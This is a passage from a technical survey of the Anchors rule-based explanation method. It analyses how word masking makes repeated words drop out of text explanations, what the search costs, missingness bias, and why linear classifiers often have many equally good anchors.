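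Blanc and colleagues avoid the hardness results by proving a weaker guarantee. For binary features and uniformly random inputs, their algorithm finds a rule with error at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of input. The rule's length is bounded by a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the average certificate complexity, the average number of features needed to determine an input's prediction with certainty. The number of features $d$ doesn't appear in this bound. The algorithm may fail on some inputs, and because the bound uses an average, the rule it finds for a particular input can be much longer than the shortest one.

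The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. The bound in the proof grows with the sixth power of the average and, for $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, includes a factor of more than $10^{70}$, so it limits the length of the rule only for astronomically large inputs. It never limits the length for the functions in this section. Every input to a majority vote needs $(n+1)/2$ features for certainty, and every input to parity needs all $n$, so the bound exceeds the number of features.

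Each rule the algorithm returns is a path from the root to a leaf of one large decision tree, which the algorithm never builds in full. No input can follow two paths, so two rules with opposite predictions cannot both apply to the same record. Anchors produced such conflicts on the census, prisoner and loan data.

Decision trees connect single predictions to the question of whether a whole model has a simple approximation. If a tree of depth ten agrees with the model on nearly all inputs, then most inputs have a precise rule of at most ten conditions. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, examine how deep such a tree must be when each branching uses a condition from a fixed, simple family. They prove that there are only three possibilities:

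- Under some distribution of inputs, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the model. This happens when the model labels the points inside a disk and the conditions are vertical lines.
- Trees can get as close as desired under every distribution, but no depth is enough for a given accuracy under all of them. This is the case for the disk when the conditions are lines in any direction, since inputs may crowd ever closer to its edge.
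- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy. The disk falls into this group if no inputs lie in a thin ring around its edge.

There is no case between the last two, such as one where the depth must grow slowly as the accuracy rises. The theorem requires the family of conditions to have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a family is. For richer families, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

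A fixed depth can still be large. A model with $n$ yes/no features always belongs to the last group, because a tree of depth $n$ that tests every feature reproduces it exactly. Parity needs that full depth, since any shorter path leaves a feature untested and is right only half the time. For a particular model with a finite number of features, what matters is how large the fixed depth is, which the three-way division does not show. Bressan and colleagues also do not address how much computation it takes to find the tree.

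### What the search costs

Even where a short rule exists, Anchors needs many queries to find it. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, put the average cost of explaining one prediction at

$$O\big(k\cdot n\log n\cdot\log(n/\tau)\cdot T\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of conditions in the final rule, $n$ the number of features, $\tau$ the precision threshold and $T$ the time the model takes to answer one query. The factor $k$ is there because each added condition takes another round of sampling. With a rule of fixed length, going from 101 to 10,001 features would multiply the cost by about 390. For the majority vote the rule also grows from 16 to 164 conditions, which raises the factor to about 4,000.

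Their method stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8 from each search. When a similar enough input arrives, the method replaces each feature in the stored rule with the closest feature of the new input, then resumes the usual search until the rule's precision reaches 0.95. They compared it with the original on models that predict income, the sentiment of film reviews and the content of images.

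| Task | Model | Anchors, seconds per input | MAnchors, seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | random forest | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Income | neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Income | boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Film reviews | random forest | 32 | 19 |
| Film reviews | Llama 3 (8B) | 513 | 59 |
| Images | YOLOv8 | 61 | 32 |

The two review models received the same texts, yet explaining Llama took 16 times as long as explaining the random forest. Most of that gap is probably the time it takes to query a language model with eight billion parameters. The number of samples also fell most for Llama, by 87%. Its rules became slightly worse, with 5.39 conditions on average instead of 4.34 and a coverage of 0.09 instead of 0.10, because a rule reused from a different review can include conditions that the new one doesn't need.

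Storing rules makes the search faster but cannot shorten a rule that has to be long. For the majority vote with 101 features, a stored rule at a precision of 0.8 already has nine conditions, and the search still has to add seven more. For parity, only the full anchor reaches 0.8, so the next search could finish almost at once but would again return every feature of the input.

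## Repeated words that drop out of text explanations

Majority votes and parity need long rules because every feature matters. On text, Anchors can instead return a rule that is too short. If a review repeats a word often enough, the way Anchors alters the text may cause it to leave that word out of the explanation, even though the model would not make the same prediction without the word.

### How Anchors alters a text

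Lopardo and colleagues found that the public code, by default, makes identical copies of the text and goes through it one position at a time, skipping the positions that the rule fixes. At every other position, it replaces the word with the placeholder UNK (for "unknown") in about half of the copies, chosen at random. Each replacement is therefore a fair coin flip, as in the majority vote. Seldon's Alibi code follows the same steps by default, according to *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text*, its reference page for the text version.

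Anchors flips a separate coin for each word position, so in "Food is very very good" one "very" can be removed while the other stays. A rule that contains "very" fixes only one of the two positions. LIME instead picks a random number of distinct words and removes every occurrence of each, so it keeps or removes both copies of "very" together.

Lopardo and colleagues point out that, as of February 2023, the official code did not include the similar-word replacement that Ribeiro and colleagues describe in the 2018 paper. Instead, the code offered replacement by BERT, a language model that guesses missing words from their context. Alibi can use similar words or language models to replace words, as alternatives to UNK.

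### The fifth "very"

Lopardo and colleagues study a model that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is those two words, as it should be. Fixing "good" alone gives a precision of 0.5, because a coin flip removes "very" from half of the copies.

If the review contains "very" twice, the coins have four equally likely outcomes, and only one of them removes both copies, so the rule "good" has a precision of 0.75. With $m$ copies, all of them disappear with probability $2^{-m}$, so the precision is $1-2^{-m}$. This is 0.875 for three copies, 0.9375 for four and 0.969 for five. At a threshold of 0.95, "very" stays in the anchor with four copies and drops out with five, even though the model is the same and its prediction still depends on the word.

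The breakpoint follows from the precision threshold $\tau$. A word that the model requires can drop out of the rule once

$$1-2^{-m}\ge\tau,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m\ge\log_2\frac{1}{1-\tau}$$

For $\tau=0.95$, the right-hand side is $\log_2 20\approx4.32$, so the word drops out at five occurrences. It drops out at four for a threshold of 0.90, seven for 0.99, and ten for 0.999. Each extra copy halves the chance of losing the word, so even a very strict threshold delays the effect by only a few copies.

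Lopardo and colleagues checked the prediction by running the default code 100 times on a review with four copies of "very" and 100 times on one with five. With five, "very" disappeared from the anchor in most runs. Some variation is unavoidable this close to the threshold, because it takes about 1,500 altered copies of the review to make the gap between a precision of 0.9375 and one of 0.95 twice the standard error.

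The same calculation works for a model that requires several words. If a rule leaves out a set $S$ of them, and word $j$ occurs $m_j$ times, the precision is

$$\prod_{j\in S}\left(1-2^{-m_j}\right)$$

The most repeated words are the safest to leave out, so the shortest rule keeps the words that occur least often. Suppose a model requires "clean", "quiet" and "cheap", and a hotel review contains "clean" six times, "quiet" five times and "cheap" once. Leaving out the first two gives a precision of $0.984\times0.969\approx0.954$, so the anchor is "cheap" alone. A guest who wrote almost entirely about cleanliness and quiet would see "cheap" given as the explanation for the positive label. If "clean" also occurred five times, the precision would be 0.938, which is too low. The rule would then have to keep either "clean" or "quiet" as well, with no reason to prefer one over the other.

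Repeating every required word empties the rule. The table returns to the model that looks for "very" and "good".

| Copies of "very" | Copies of "good" | Precision of "good" alone | Precision with no conditions | Shortest rule at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.469 | *very*, *good* |
| 5 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.484 | *good* |
| 5 | 5 | 0.969 | 0.938 | *good* or *very* |
| 6 | 5 | 0.984 | 0.954 | no conditions |
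| 6 | 6 | 0.984 | 0.969 | no conditions |

In the last row, about 97% of the copies keep at least one occurrence of each word, whatever the rule. Lopardo and colleagues exclude the empty rule from their definition of an anchor, so their theorem predicts a one-word rule here. But the search can stop at the empty rule, and the user then sees no highlighted words, even though the review contains the two decisive words twelve times.

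### What the short rule gets wrong

The rule "good" is partly justified. In a review with five copies of "very", deleting any one of them, or any four, doesn't change the prediction, so a method that treats each occurrence as a separate feature need not include any of them in the rule.

But the reader sees only the word, without its position, and will look for it in other reviews. "Food is good" satisfies the rule and gets a negative label. Suppose a collection has 200 reviews containing "good", and 50 of them also contain "very". The rule applies to all 200 but is right about only 50, so its precision is 0.25 instead of the reported 0.969. The reported figure is correct for altered copies of one review, in which "very" almost always survives, but it is a poor guide to the rule's precision on other reviews.

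In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau call the effect surprising and undesirable, especially because the user does not control the breakpoint. A user can move it indirectly by changing the precision threshold, but that also lengthens the rules for every other text, and few users would know that the threshold affects the breakpoint.

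Masking all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does, would remove the effect. The rule "good" would then have a precision of 0.5 however often "very" appeared, and the anchor would always contain both words. But the method could no longer show when the number of occurrences matters. For example, suppose a spam filter blocks any message that contains "free" at least three times, and a message contains it six times. If each occurrence is masked independently with probability 0.5, fixing two copies of "free" gives a precision of 0.9375 and fixing three gives 1. The anchor is "free, free, free", which matches the filter's rule. If all six are masked or kept together, the anchor is just "free".

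The problem is more common in longer texts. Lopardo and colleagues counted repetitions in two of their datasets. Restaurant reviews averaged 11 words, and words rarely occurred more than three times, so the effect should be almost absent. In a sample of Yelp reviews, which averaged 133 words, a word occurred about 1.5 times on average, but some occurred more than ten times and one occurred 75 times. Most of the heavily repeated words are probably "the" and "and", which matter little for predicting sentiment, but a long complaint can easily contain "not" five times.

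The public code can also include a word that the model ignores. Lopardo and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search, which compares all possible rules by their exact precision, never does this. But when they ran the default code 100 times on a classifier that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero, "indie" appeared in four anchors. They attribute this to the approximate search. A user cannot tell from the highlighted words which ones were included by accident or which required words are missing.

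### A second route to the same label

Words can drop out of an explanation without being repeated if the text meets two conditions that are each enough for the prediction. Suppose a model labels a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". The review "Not a bad place, good food" meets both conditions, and each word occurs once. The candidate rules compare as follows.

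| Rule | Precision | Coverage over altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.625 | 1 |
| *not* | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| *bad* | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| *good* | 1 | 0.5 |
| *not*, *bad* | 1 | 0.25 |

Both "good" and the pair "not, bad" guarantee the label, but "good" is shorter and applies to more texts. Lopardo and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search, again excluding the empty rule, returns "good" at any threshold. The default code always picked the shorter condition in 100 runs on each of four reviews with such a choice. The authors consider this satisfying because an anchor is meant to be a short sufficient rule.

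Lopardo and Garreau were more critical of the same behaviour in 2022. They ran Anchors on one review with this model and with a simpler model that checks only for "good", and got identical explanations. A user therefore cannot tell the two models apart, although their predictions differ for every review that contains "not bad" but not "good".

If the anchor for a review is "good", a user can predict the label of the next review that contains the word, but can't tell how to change the label. Suppose a forum's filter blocks any post that contains a certain insult or a certain pair of other words, and a post contains all three. If the anchor is just the insult, the writer will delete it and the filter will block the post again. The anchor was accurate as a sufficient condition, but most people would read it to mean that the post was blocked because of that word.

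Repeated words can also raise a rule's precision when there is more than one route to the same label. In the review above, the rule "not" fails only if the coins remove every "bad" and every "good", so its precision is $1-2^{-(m_{bad}+m_{good})}$. If the two words occur five times in total, its precision is 0.969. An exhaustive search would still choose "good", whose precision is 1, but Lopardo and colleagues note that the public code skips this final comparison among rules of equal length. The code could therefore report "not" as the whole explanation for a positive label.

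A second rule that gives the same label also lowers the breakpoint. Lopardo and Garreau tested a model that accepts "not" and "bad", or "very" and "good", on reviews that differed only in the number of times "very" occurred. If "good" is fixed and each occurrence of the other three words is kept with probability 1/2, the label is lost only when every "very" disappears and "not" and "bad" do not both survive. The precision is $1-\tfrac34\cdot2^{-m}$, which is 0.906 for three copies of "very" and 0.953 for four, so the word can drop out at the fourth copy instead of the fifth. The anchors in their experiment changed with the number of copies, as the theory suggests.

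### LIME on the same models

Lopardo and Garreau chose such simple models because the right answer is known in advance. They ran LIME and Anchors 100 times on each text.

| Model is positive if the review contains | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | high weight on "good", almost none elsewhere | *good* |
| "very" and "good" | equal weights, however often each occurs | both words, until one occurs five times |
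| ("not" and "bad") or "good" | equal weights on "not" and "bad", a higher one on "good" | *good* |
| ("not" and "bad") or ("very" and "good") | equal weights on all four words | depends on how often each occurs |

LIME identifies every word that each of these models uses, while Anchors often identifies only some of them. But LIME's equal weights in the last row do not show which words belong together. A reader could not tell from them that "not" and "good" give a negative label without the other two words, whereas a two-word anchor identifies one such pair.

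They also compared the methods on logistic models, which add up a weight for each word, so the most important words in a review are known exactly. For a three-word anchor, they compared both the anchor and LIME's top three words with the three most important words. The score is the number of words the two lists share divided by the number of distinct words in them. Anchors averaged 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on IMDB film reviews, and LIME scored higher. LIME was also faster, taking 0.73 seconds per film review against 33.9 for Anchors.

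This score favours LIME by design, because an anchor doesn't have to contain the words with the largest weights, and for confidently classified reviews the anchor method picks one of many equally short anchors. The results on the if-then models are more informative, because the words missing from those explanations are necessary for the model's prediction.

### What precision on masked text measures

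Lopardo and colleagues study classifiers that turn a text into word counts before processing it. UNK is not in such a classifier's vocabulary, so replacing a word with UNK is the same as deleting it, and the placeholder itself cannot affect the prediction. Even then, the reported precision measures only how likely the label is to stay the same when words are deleted, not when other words replace them.

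Seldon's tutorial *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* uses a logistic model based on word counts that is right on 76% of its test reviews. The model labels this sentence negative: "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". The tutorial explains the prediction five times, changing only the method used to alter words outside the rule.

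| Replacement for a masked word | Anchor | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| UNK | *flashy* | 0.99 |
| one of the 100 most similar words | *exercise*, *vapid* | 0.99 |
| one of the 20 most similar words, closest ones favoured | *exercise*, *flashy* | 1.00 |
| a language model's guess, all gaps filled at once | *exercise*, *flashy*, *opaque* | 0.95 |
| a language model's guess, one gap at a time | *flashy*, *exercise*, *vapid* | 0.96 |

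With UNK replacement, "flashy" looks decisive because the other words can only disappear. A language model (here DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT) replaces them with words that have their own weights. Some of the copies that became positive have "deeply enjoyable" or "highly imaginative" in place of "emotionally vapid". Real reviews that contain "flashy" also contain other words, some of them positive, so we can infer little about those reviews from the precision of 0.99. This example covers one sentence and one classifier, and the difference might be smaller for other texts.

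The alternatives also have problems. Substituting similar words produced copies such as "a medio flashy but narratively blue and economically vapid exercise", which is hardly more natural than a row of placeholders. The language model's copies are fluent, but nearly all of them still have the form "a … flashy but … exercise in …". A precision of 0.95 on variations of a single sentence does not estimate the precision on whole reviews that contain the same three words.

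Lopardo and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with BERT replacement, on 50 restaurant reviews and a small neural network. The anchors still consisted mostly of the words their theory predicts for neural networks, with an average overlap of 0.83. As in Seldon's example, the anchors were longer than with UNK replacement. The search also took ten times as long.

Fluent replacement wouldn't necessarily stop repeated words from dropping out. Given "Food is very … very good", a language model may well put "very" back into the gap. If each occurrence is still "very" after the alteration with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, all four copies of the word disappear with probability $0.4^4\approx0.026$, so the word drops out at the fourth copy rather than the fifth.

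### Masking with current language models

Neural language models process the placeholder as part of the text, so it can change the prediction by itself. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study this distortion, called missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on original and masked inputs. If masking only removed information in a neutral way, these frequencies should stay the same. Their clearest example is an image classifier that finds a brain tumour in a scan but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible.

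Such a bias would affect anchors much as the imbalanced census data does. If a text full of placeholders biases a classifier toward "negative", negative reviews get short or empty anchors, and positive reviews need long rules to outweigh the bias. This difference in length would come from the placeholder rather than from anything in the reviews.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the model by fitting a linear adjustment to its output scores, so that the prediction for a masked input matches the prediction for the original as often as possible. For text, they tested this on medical questions with the 8B version of Llama 3.1, replacing words with the string UNKWORDS. Other ways of replacing the masked features (for text, deleting the words) gave inconsistent results across their datasets. They checked the effect on LIME and SHAP, another method that assigns weights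 to features, but not on Anchors.

Applying the correction to Anchors would tend to shorten the rules, because the adjustment is fitted to make predictions for masked copies match the original prediction more often, which is what precision measures. But the rules would describe the adjusted model, which is a problem if the unadjusted one is in use. The correction also needs the model's output scores, which companies that sell access to a language model do not always provide, while Anchors needs only the predicted label.

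Another approach is to avoid broken text. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, keep LIME's weights but have a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill in the masked words and leave the others unchanged. It writes 20 versions of each text, and it has to preserve the original label in half of them and tries to change it in the other half.

The evaluation compared the method's weights on 150 texts classified by BERT models with the words that human annotators had marked as important. The score is the chance that a marked word gets a higher weight than an unmarked one, so random weights would score 0.5. The new method scored 0.681 on film reviews, 34% better than LIME, and 0.598 on sentences with grammatical errors, 135% better. These gains imply that LIME, which deletes words, scored about 0.51 and 0.25, so they partly reflect how poorly it did. The test also rewards agreement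 with people, so an accurate explanation would score poorly if the classifier relied on words that no person would choose.

The instructions to the language model would distort an anchor's precision. Nearly any rule gets a high precision if the model must preserve the label, and a low one if it must change it. A fair test would have to fill the gaps without using the label. An anchor search may also need a thousand or more versions of the text to settle a close case, while 20 are enough for LIME-LLM.

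Some language models learn a placeholder during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words at any position and so learns to treat the mask symbol as carrying no information. Autoregressive models, which write text from left to right, have no such symbol. The paper uses the mask symbol for a gradient-based explanation method, not for rules. For anchors, a familiar placeholder might reduce the bias, but the fifth "very" would still drop out because that effect comes from the coin flips.

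Common practice has changed less than these proposals might suggest. *LAMP* (2025), a method for explaining large language models, uses the official Anchors package as a baseline with its default settings, which mask words. Other recent work alters units larger than single words. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests whether the explanations that language models give for their own answers are faithful. It uses a second language model to make realistic changes to whole ideas in the input, instead of deleting or swapping words at random. This would also deal with repetition, as long as the second model finds every place where the idea occurs.

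*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) applies rules about whole sources to language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. In its medical example, the model consistently recommends treatments known to be ineffective as long as one particular source is present. The prompt still reads normally when a whole source is removed, but sources can repeat each other just as words do. If five sources made the same false claim and a search like that of Anchors flipped a coin to decide whether to keep each one, the claim would remain in 31 of 32 copies of the prompt on average. The anchor would be empty, and the user would not learn that the answer depended on any of the five sources.

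## Reviews with many equally good anchors

The if-then models above depend on two or three known words, but most classifiers that work from word counts give some weight to every word in their vocabulary. Lopardo and colleagues worked out which words an anchor should contain for the simplest of these, linear classifiers. Their result implies a single best rule when the words have clearly different weights. When many words have similar weights, or the model is very confident, a review has many equally good anchors, and the user sees only one of them.

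### How a linear classifier scores a review

The classifier first turns the text into numbers, usually with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives more weight to words that are rare in the training collection. In the version that Lopardo and colleagues study, the number for word $j$ in text $z$ is

$$\varphi(z)_j=m_j(z)\,v_j,\qquad v_j=\ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1$$

Here $m_j(z)$ is the number of times the word appears in $z$, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection, and $N_j$ is the number of texts that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, $v_j$ is 1 for a word that every review contains, 3.3 for a word in 100 reviews and 7.2 for a word in a single review. Most words are rare, so $v_j$ is typically about 7 in the restaurant and Yelp data.

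A linear classifier multiplies each of these numbers by a learned coefficient $\lambda_j$, adds the products to an intercept $\lambda_0$, and labels the review positive if the resulting score is above zero. Logistic models and the perceptron (an early one-layer neural network) work this way. Each occurrence of word $j$ therefore adds the word's weight, $w_j=\lambda_j v_j$, to the score.

### Which words enter the anchor first

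Word masking keeps each occurrence outside the rule with probability 1/2. If the rule fixes $a_j$ of the $m_j$ occurrences of word $j$, the score of an altered copy is a sum of independent coin flips, and such sums roughly follow a normal curve. Dividing the average score by its standard deviation gives the precision:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda_0+\frac12\sum_j w_j(m_j+a_j)}{\frac12\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2(m_j-a_j)}}\right)$$

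Lopardo and colleagues bound the error of this approximation under two assumptions: no word in the review has a weight of zero, and the rule fixes at most half of the review. The bound is

$$7.15\left(\frac{\max_j w_j^2}{\min_j w_j^2}\right)^{3/2}\left(\frac{\max_j m_j}{\min_j m_j}\right)^{3/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

where $d$ is the number of distinct words. As a guarantee this is weak. Even if all the weights have the same size and no word repeats, the bound is 0.7 for 100 words and falls below 0.05 only beyond 20,000. The better evidence is a simulation with 100,000 random draws, in which the formula fitted well even for short texts, though less well for rules that fixed more than half of the words.

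Their next result shows that an exhaustive search using this formula as the precision selects a rule containing only words with positive weights. The rule includes every occurrence of the word with the largest weight, then every occurrence of the word with the next largest, and so on until it reaches the threshold. The theorem assumes that at least one weight is positive, that no two weights are equal, and that the intercept is greater than minus half the review's score. The last condition keeps the average score of the altered copies above zero.

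Two rules that differ in one word show why heavier words come first. The first rule fixes a word of weight 6 and leaves a word of weight 4 to the coin, and the second does the reverse. If the free word survives, the copies have the same score. If it disappears, the first rule's copy keeps 6 points and the second rule's copy keeps 4, so the first rule is at least as precise. Fixing a negative word can never raise the precision, because a copy always scores lower with that word than without it.

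This argument holds for the exact precision, but the normal formula can be wrong when one negative word has a very large weight. For a review with 30 words of weight 1 and one of weight −8, the formula gives a higher precision for fixing the −8 word than for fixing a word of weight 1, because fixing the −8 word removes most of the variance.

This order does not depend on how many times a word occurs. Suppose a review's score comes from the three words below, plus "slow" (twice, at −5 each) and "bland" (once, at −4), with an intercept of zero. The total score is 15. With no conditions, the precision is 0.849.

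| Word | Occurrences | Weight of each | Total added to the score | Precision if the rule fixes one occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *superb* | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.952 |
| *friendly* | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.918 |
| *nice* | 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.900 |

The anchor is "superb", although "nice" adds more than twice as much to the score. Deleting "superb" leaves a score of 9 and a positive label, while deleting all five copies of "nice" lowers the score to zero and makes the label negative. A reader who used the anchor to find the word the label depends on most would get the wrong answer.

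Lopardo and colleagues call the theorem reassuring because the search keeps only words that support the prediction and starts with the most influential. This is fair if "influential" means the effect of a single occurrence. But the factor $v_j$ is larger for rarer words, so if two words have the same coefficient, the search first adds the one that appears in fewer reviews. The resulting rule applies to fewer real reviews than a rule of the same length made of common words.

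### A hundred words of equal weight

The theorem rules out ties by assumption, but real reviews can contain many words of similar weight. In an extreme case, a review has 100 distinct words, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and a score of exactly zero counts as positive. If 53 words are positive and 47 negative, the score is 6. A copy keeps the label if the surviving positive words are at least as many as the surviving negative ones. Fixing $k$ positive words gives a precision of

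$$\mathrm{prec}(k)=P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(100-k,\tfrac12)\ge 47-k\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,\tfrac12)$ is the number of heads in $n$ fair coin flips. Eight words give 0.941 and nine give 0.954, so the shortest anchor has nine words. Any nine of the 53 positive words will do, which makes about 4.4 billion anchors with the same length, the same precision and the same coverage over altered copies.

| Positive words out of 100 | Score | Precision with no conditions | Words in the shortest rule | Equally good rules |
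|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2 | 0.62 | 13 | 476 billion |
| 53 | 6 | 0.76 | 9 | 4.4 billion |
| 56 | 12 | 0.90 | 4 | 367,290 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 (the empty rule) |

A larger margin shortens the rule here, unlike in the majority vote with coin flips. Masking a word sets its contribution to zero instead of reversing it, so the copies keep half the review's margin on average.

If the search picks one of the nine-word rules at random, a given positive word has a 17% chance of being in it. The rules from two runs share 1.5 words on average, and about one pair in six has no word in common.

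With 60 positive words, the empty rule passes the threshold. If an anchor must contain at least one word, as in Lopardo and colleagues' definition, all 100 one-word rules pass. Fixing a positive word gives a precision of 0.987, and fixing a negative one gives 0.978. An exhaustive search would choose a positive word for its higher precision, but a search that accepts any short rule above the threshold could explain a positive review by one of its negative words.

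Requiring certainty instead of 95% does not produce a unique answer either. A formally sufficient set for the review with 53 positive words must guarantee the prediction even if every negative word stays and every other positive word is removed, so it needs 47 positive words. There are about 23 million ways to choose them. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives a fast algorithm that finds one smallest set for a linear classifier, and shows how to list the sets without a long wait between them, but 23 million are too many to read. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) notes that the number of such sets can grow exponentially, and proposes a single logical expression that describes them all. This expression is quick to compute if the classifier has a suitable circuit form.

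### Tests on three sets of reviews

Lopardo and colleagues checked their theorem against the public Anchors code on restaurant, Yelp and IMDB film reviews. They trained a logistic model on each dataset, and the models classified 85% to 88% of the test reviews correctly. They ran Anchors ten times, with default settings, on every review that the model labelled positive. They compared each anchor with a list of the same length, made up of the words with the largest weights $w_j$, using the same overlap score as in the comparison with LIME. For three-word lists, two shared words give a score of 0.5 and one gives 0.2.

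| Reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| all positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| model's probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| model's probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Lopardo and colleagues read these results as confirming the theorem. The results do confirm it for uncertain predictions on restaurant and Yelp reviews, but on all Yelp and IMDB reviews together, the anchors have little in common with the words the theorem predicts. The overlaps in the first row are still slightly higher than those of the anchors in the comparison with LIME, which ranked words by their total contribution to the score and so counted repetitions. Ranking by the weight of a single occurrence thus describes the anchors slightly better, as the theorem implies, although the two experiments trained their models separately.

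A confident prediction survives the loss of many words, so many short rules pass the threshold. The theorem assumes that the most precise of these rules is chosen, but the public code does not look for it, which explains the gap between the first row and the last. According to Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, a shorter account of the same work, the official code was never meant to return the best anchor.

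Review length also matters. The public code doesn't compare every rule, so Lopardo and colleagues measured the effect of this by also running an exhaustive search that estimates precision from samples. The two searches returned identical anchors for decision trees and for models that check for particular words. For logistic models, the overlap was 0.90 on the short restaurant reviews and 0.71 on the much longer Yelp reviews, so on longer reviews, part of the mismatch with the theorem comes from the shortcuts in the search. The exhaustive search took half an hour on the restaurant reviews and more than a day on the Yelp reviews, so it is too slow to use in practice.

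A further experiment lowered the intercept step by step, which made the same reviews harder to classify. As the margin shrank, new words entered the anchors in the predicted order. In one restaurant review, "great" had a weight of 207 and "amazing" a weight of 192, and they appeared in the anchors almost equally often. The choice between words can therefore be close to random even when their weights aren't exactly equal.

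### Neural networks

A neural network has no fixed weight for each word, but near a given input its output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the input. The rate of change for each word is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that word's TF-IDF value. Lopardo and colleagues used this derivative in place of $\lambda_j$, multiplied it by $v_j$, and ranked the words as before. They tested the ranking on networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, each of which classified about 90% of reviews correctly.

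| Network | Reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | all positive predictions | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| | probability below 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10 layers | all positive predictions | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| | probability below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 20 layers | all positive predictions | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| | probability below 0.75 | – | – | 0.74 |

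The dashes probably mean that the 20-layer network was never this unsure about a restaurant or Yelp review. Overlap is again higher for uncertain predictions. Lopardo and colleagues attribute the low figures to the networks' extreme confidence, which makes the choice of anchor more random. But the networks average higher overlap than the logistic model on Yelp and IMDB, so confidence alone can't explain the differences between models.

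They conjecture that the same ranking predicts the anchors of any differentiable classifier. If so, someone with access to the network could approximate its anchors with a single gradient calculation instead of thousands of queries, and without randomness from the search. They find it surprising that the best predictor is the derivative times $v_j$, without the number of occurrences, since many gradient-based explanations multiply the derivative by the whole input value.

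The conjecture is plausible for networks like these, which take word counts as input. It has less support for models that read words in order, because the experiments include none. The reasoning also has a gap, since a derivative describes the effect of small changes to the input, while masking removes about half of the words outside the rule. A strongly nonlinear network could therefore have quite different anchors from those the conjecture predicts.

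### Words that the model ignores

In the "indie" test, the public code sometimes includes a word in its anchor that the model ignores. An exhaustive search with exact precisions never does this. Fixing an ignored word leaves the precision unchanged, so the rule without it is just as precise and one word shorter.

The proof fails when the search has to estimate precision from samples, even if it checks every rule. In the example with 53 positive words, fixing one of them raises the precision from 0.758 to 0.789, while fixing an ignored word leaves it at 0.758. With 100 altered copies, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.04, so the ignored word can easily get the higher estimate. The public code builds its rule by adding words and never removes one, so it keeps any word it added by chance.

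The default settings allow for such luck. *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module*, the reference page for Seldon's version of the code, gives a default tolerance of 0.15, about five times the gain from a useful word in this example. By default, the search also keeps only one candidate rule at a time and stops at the first that qualifies. Seldon's *anchor text* page says that keeping more candidates can stop the search from getting stuck on a poor rule, but takes more computation. Keeping more wouldn't help when all the candidates are equally good.

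Lopardo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an exhaustive search using sampled estimates of precision selects the same rule as one using exact precisions. For a threshold of 0.95, this holds if the best rule has a precision of at least 0.9875, every other qualifying rule of the same length has at most 0.9625, every estimate is off by less than 0.0125, and the search using estimates raises its threshold by the size of the largest error.

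A second result gives the number of copies needed for accurate estimates. With $b$ words in the review and $n$ copies for each rule, all the estimates are within $\delta$ of the truth with probability at least

$$1-2^{\,b+1}e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

For $\delta=0.0125$ and a probability of 0.95, this comes to about 36,000 copies per rule for an 11-word review and about 307,000 for a 133-word review. These are upper limits, so fewer copies may be enough, but using anywhere near that many is impractical in a search that compares many rules.

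The more serious obstacle is the required gap between the best rule and its rivals. Lopardo and colleagues say this gap matters more than the high precision of the best rule. In the 53-word example there is no gap, because billions of rules tie. One rule then has the highest estimate only by chance, and its reported precision is likely to be too high. Some rules that are too short would also pass. With 1,000 copies per rule, about one in eight of the 886 million eight-word rules would appear to reach 0.95, although their true precision is 0.941.

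### What a reader can conclude from one rule

A user can rerun the method to see whether the rule changes. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, used the same overlap score to compare a first explanation with those from two or ten further runs on the same text. A score of 1 means every run gave the same explanation.

| Texts | Model | Anchors | LIME |
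|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Yelp reviews | random forest | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| IMDB reviews | RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 |
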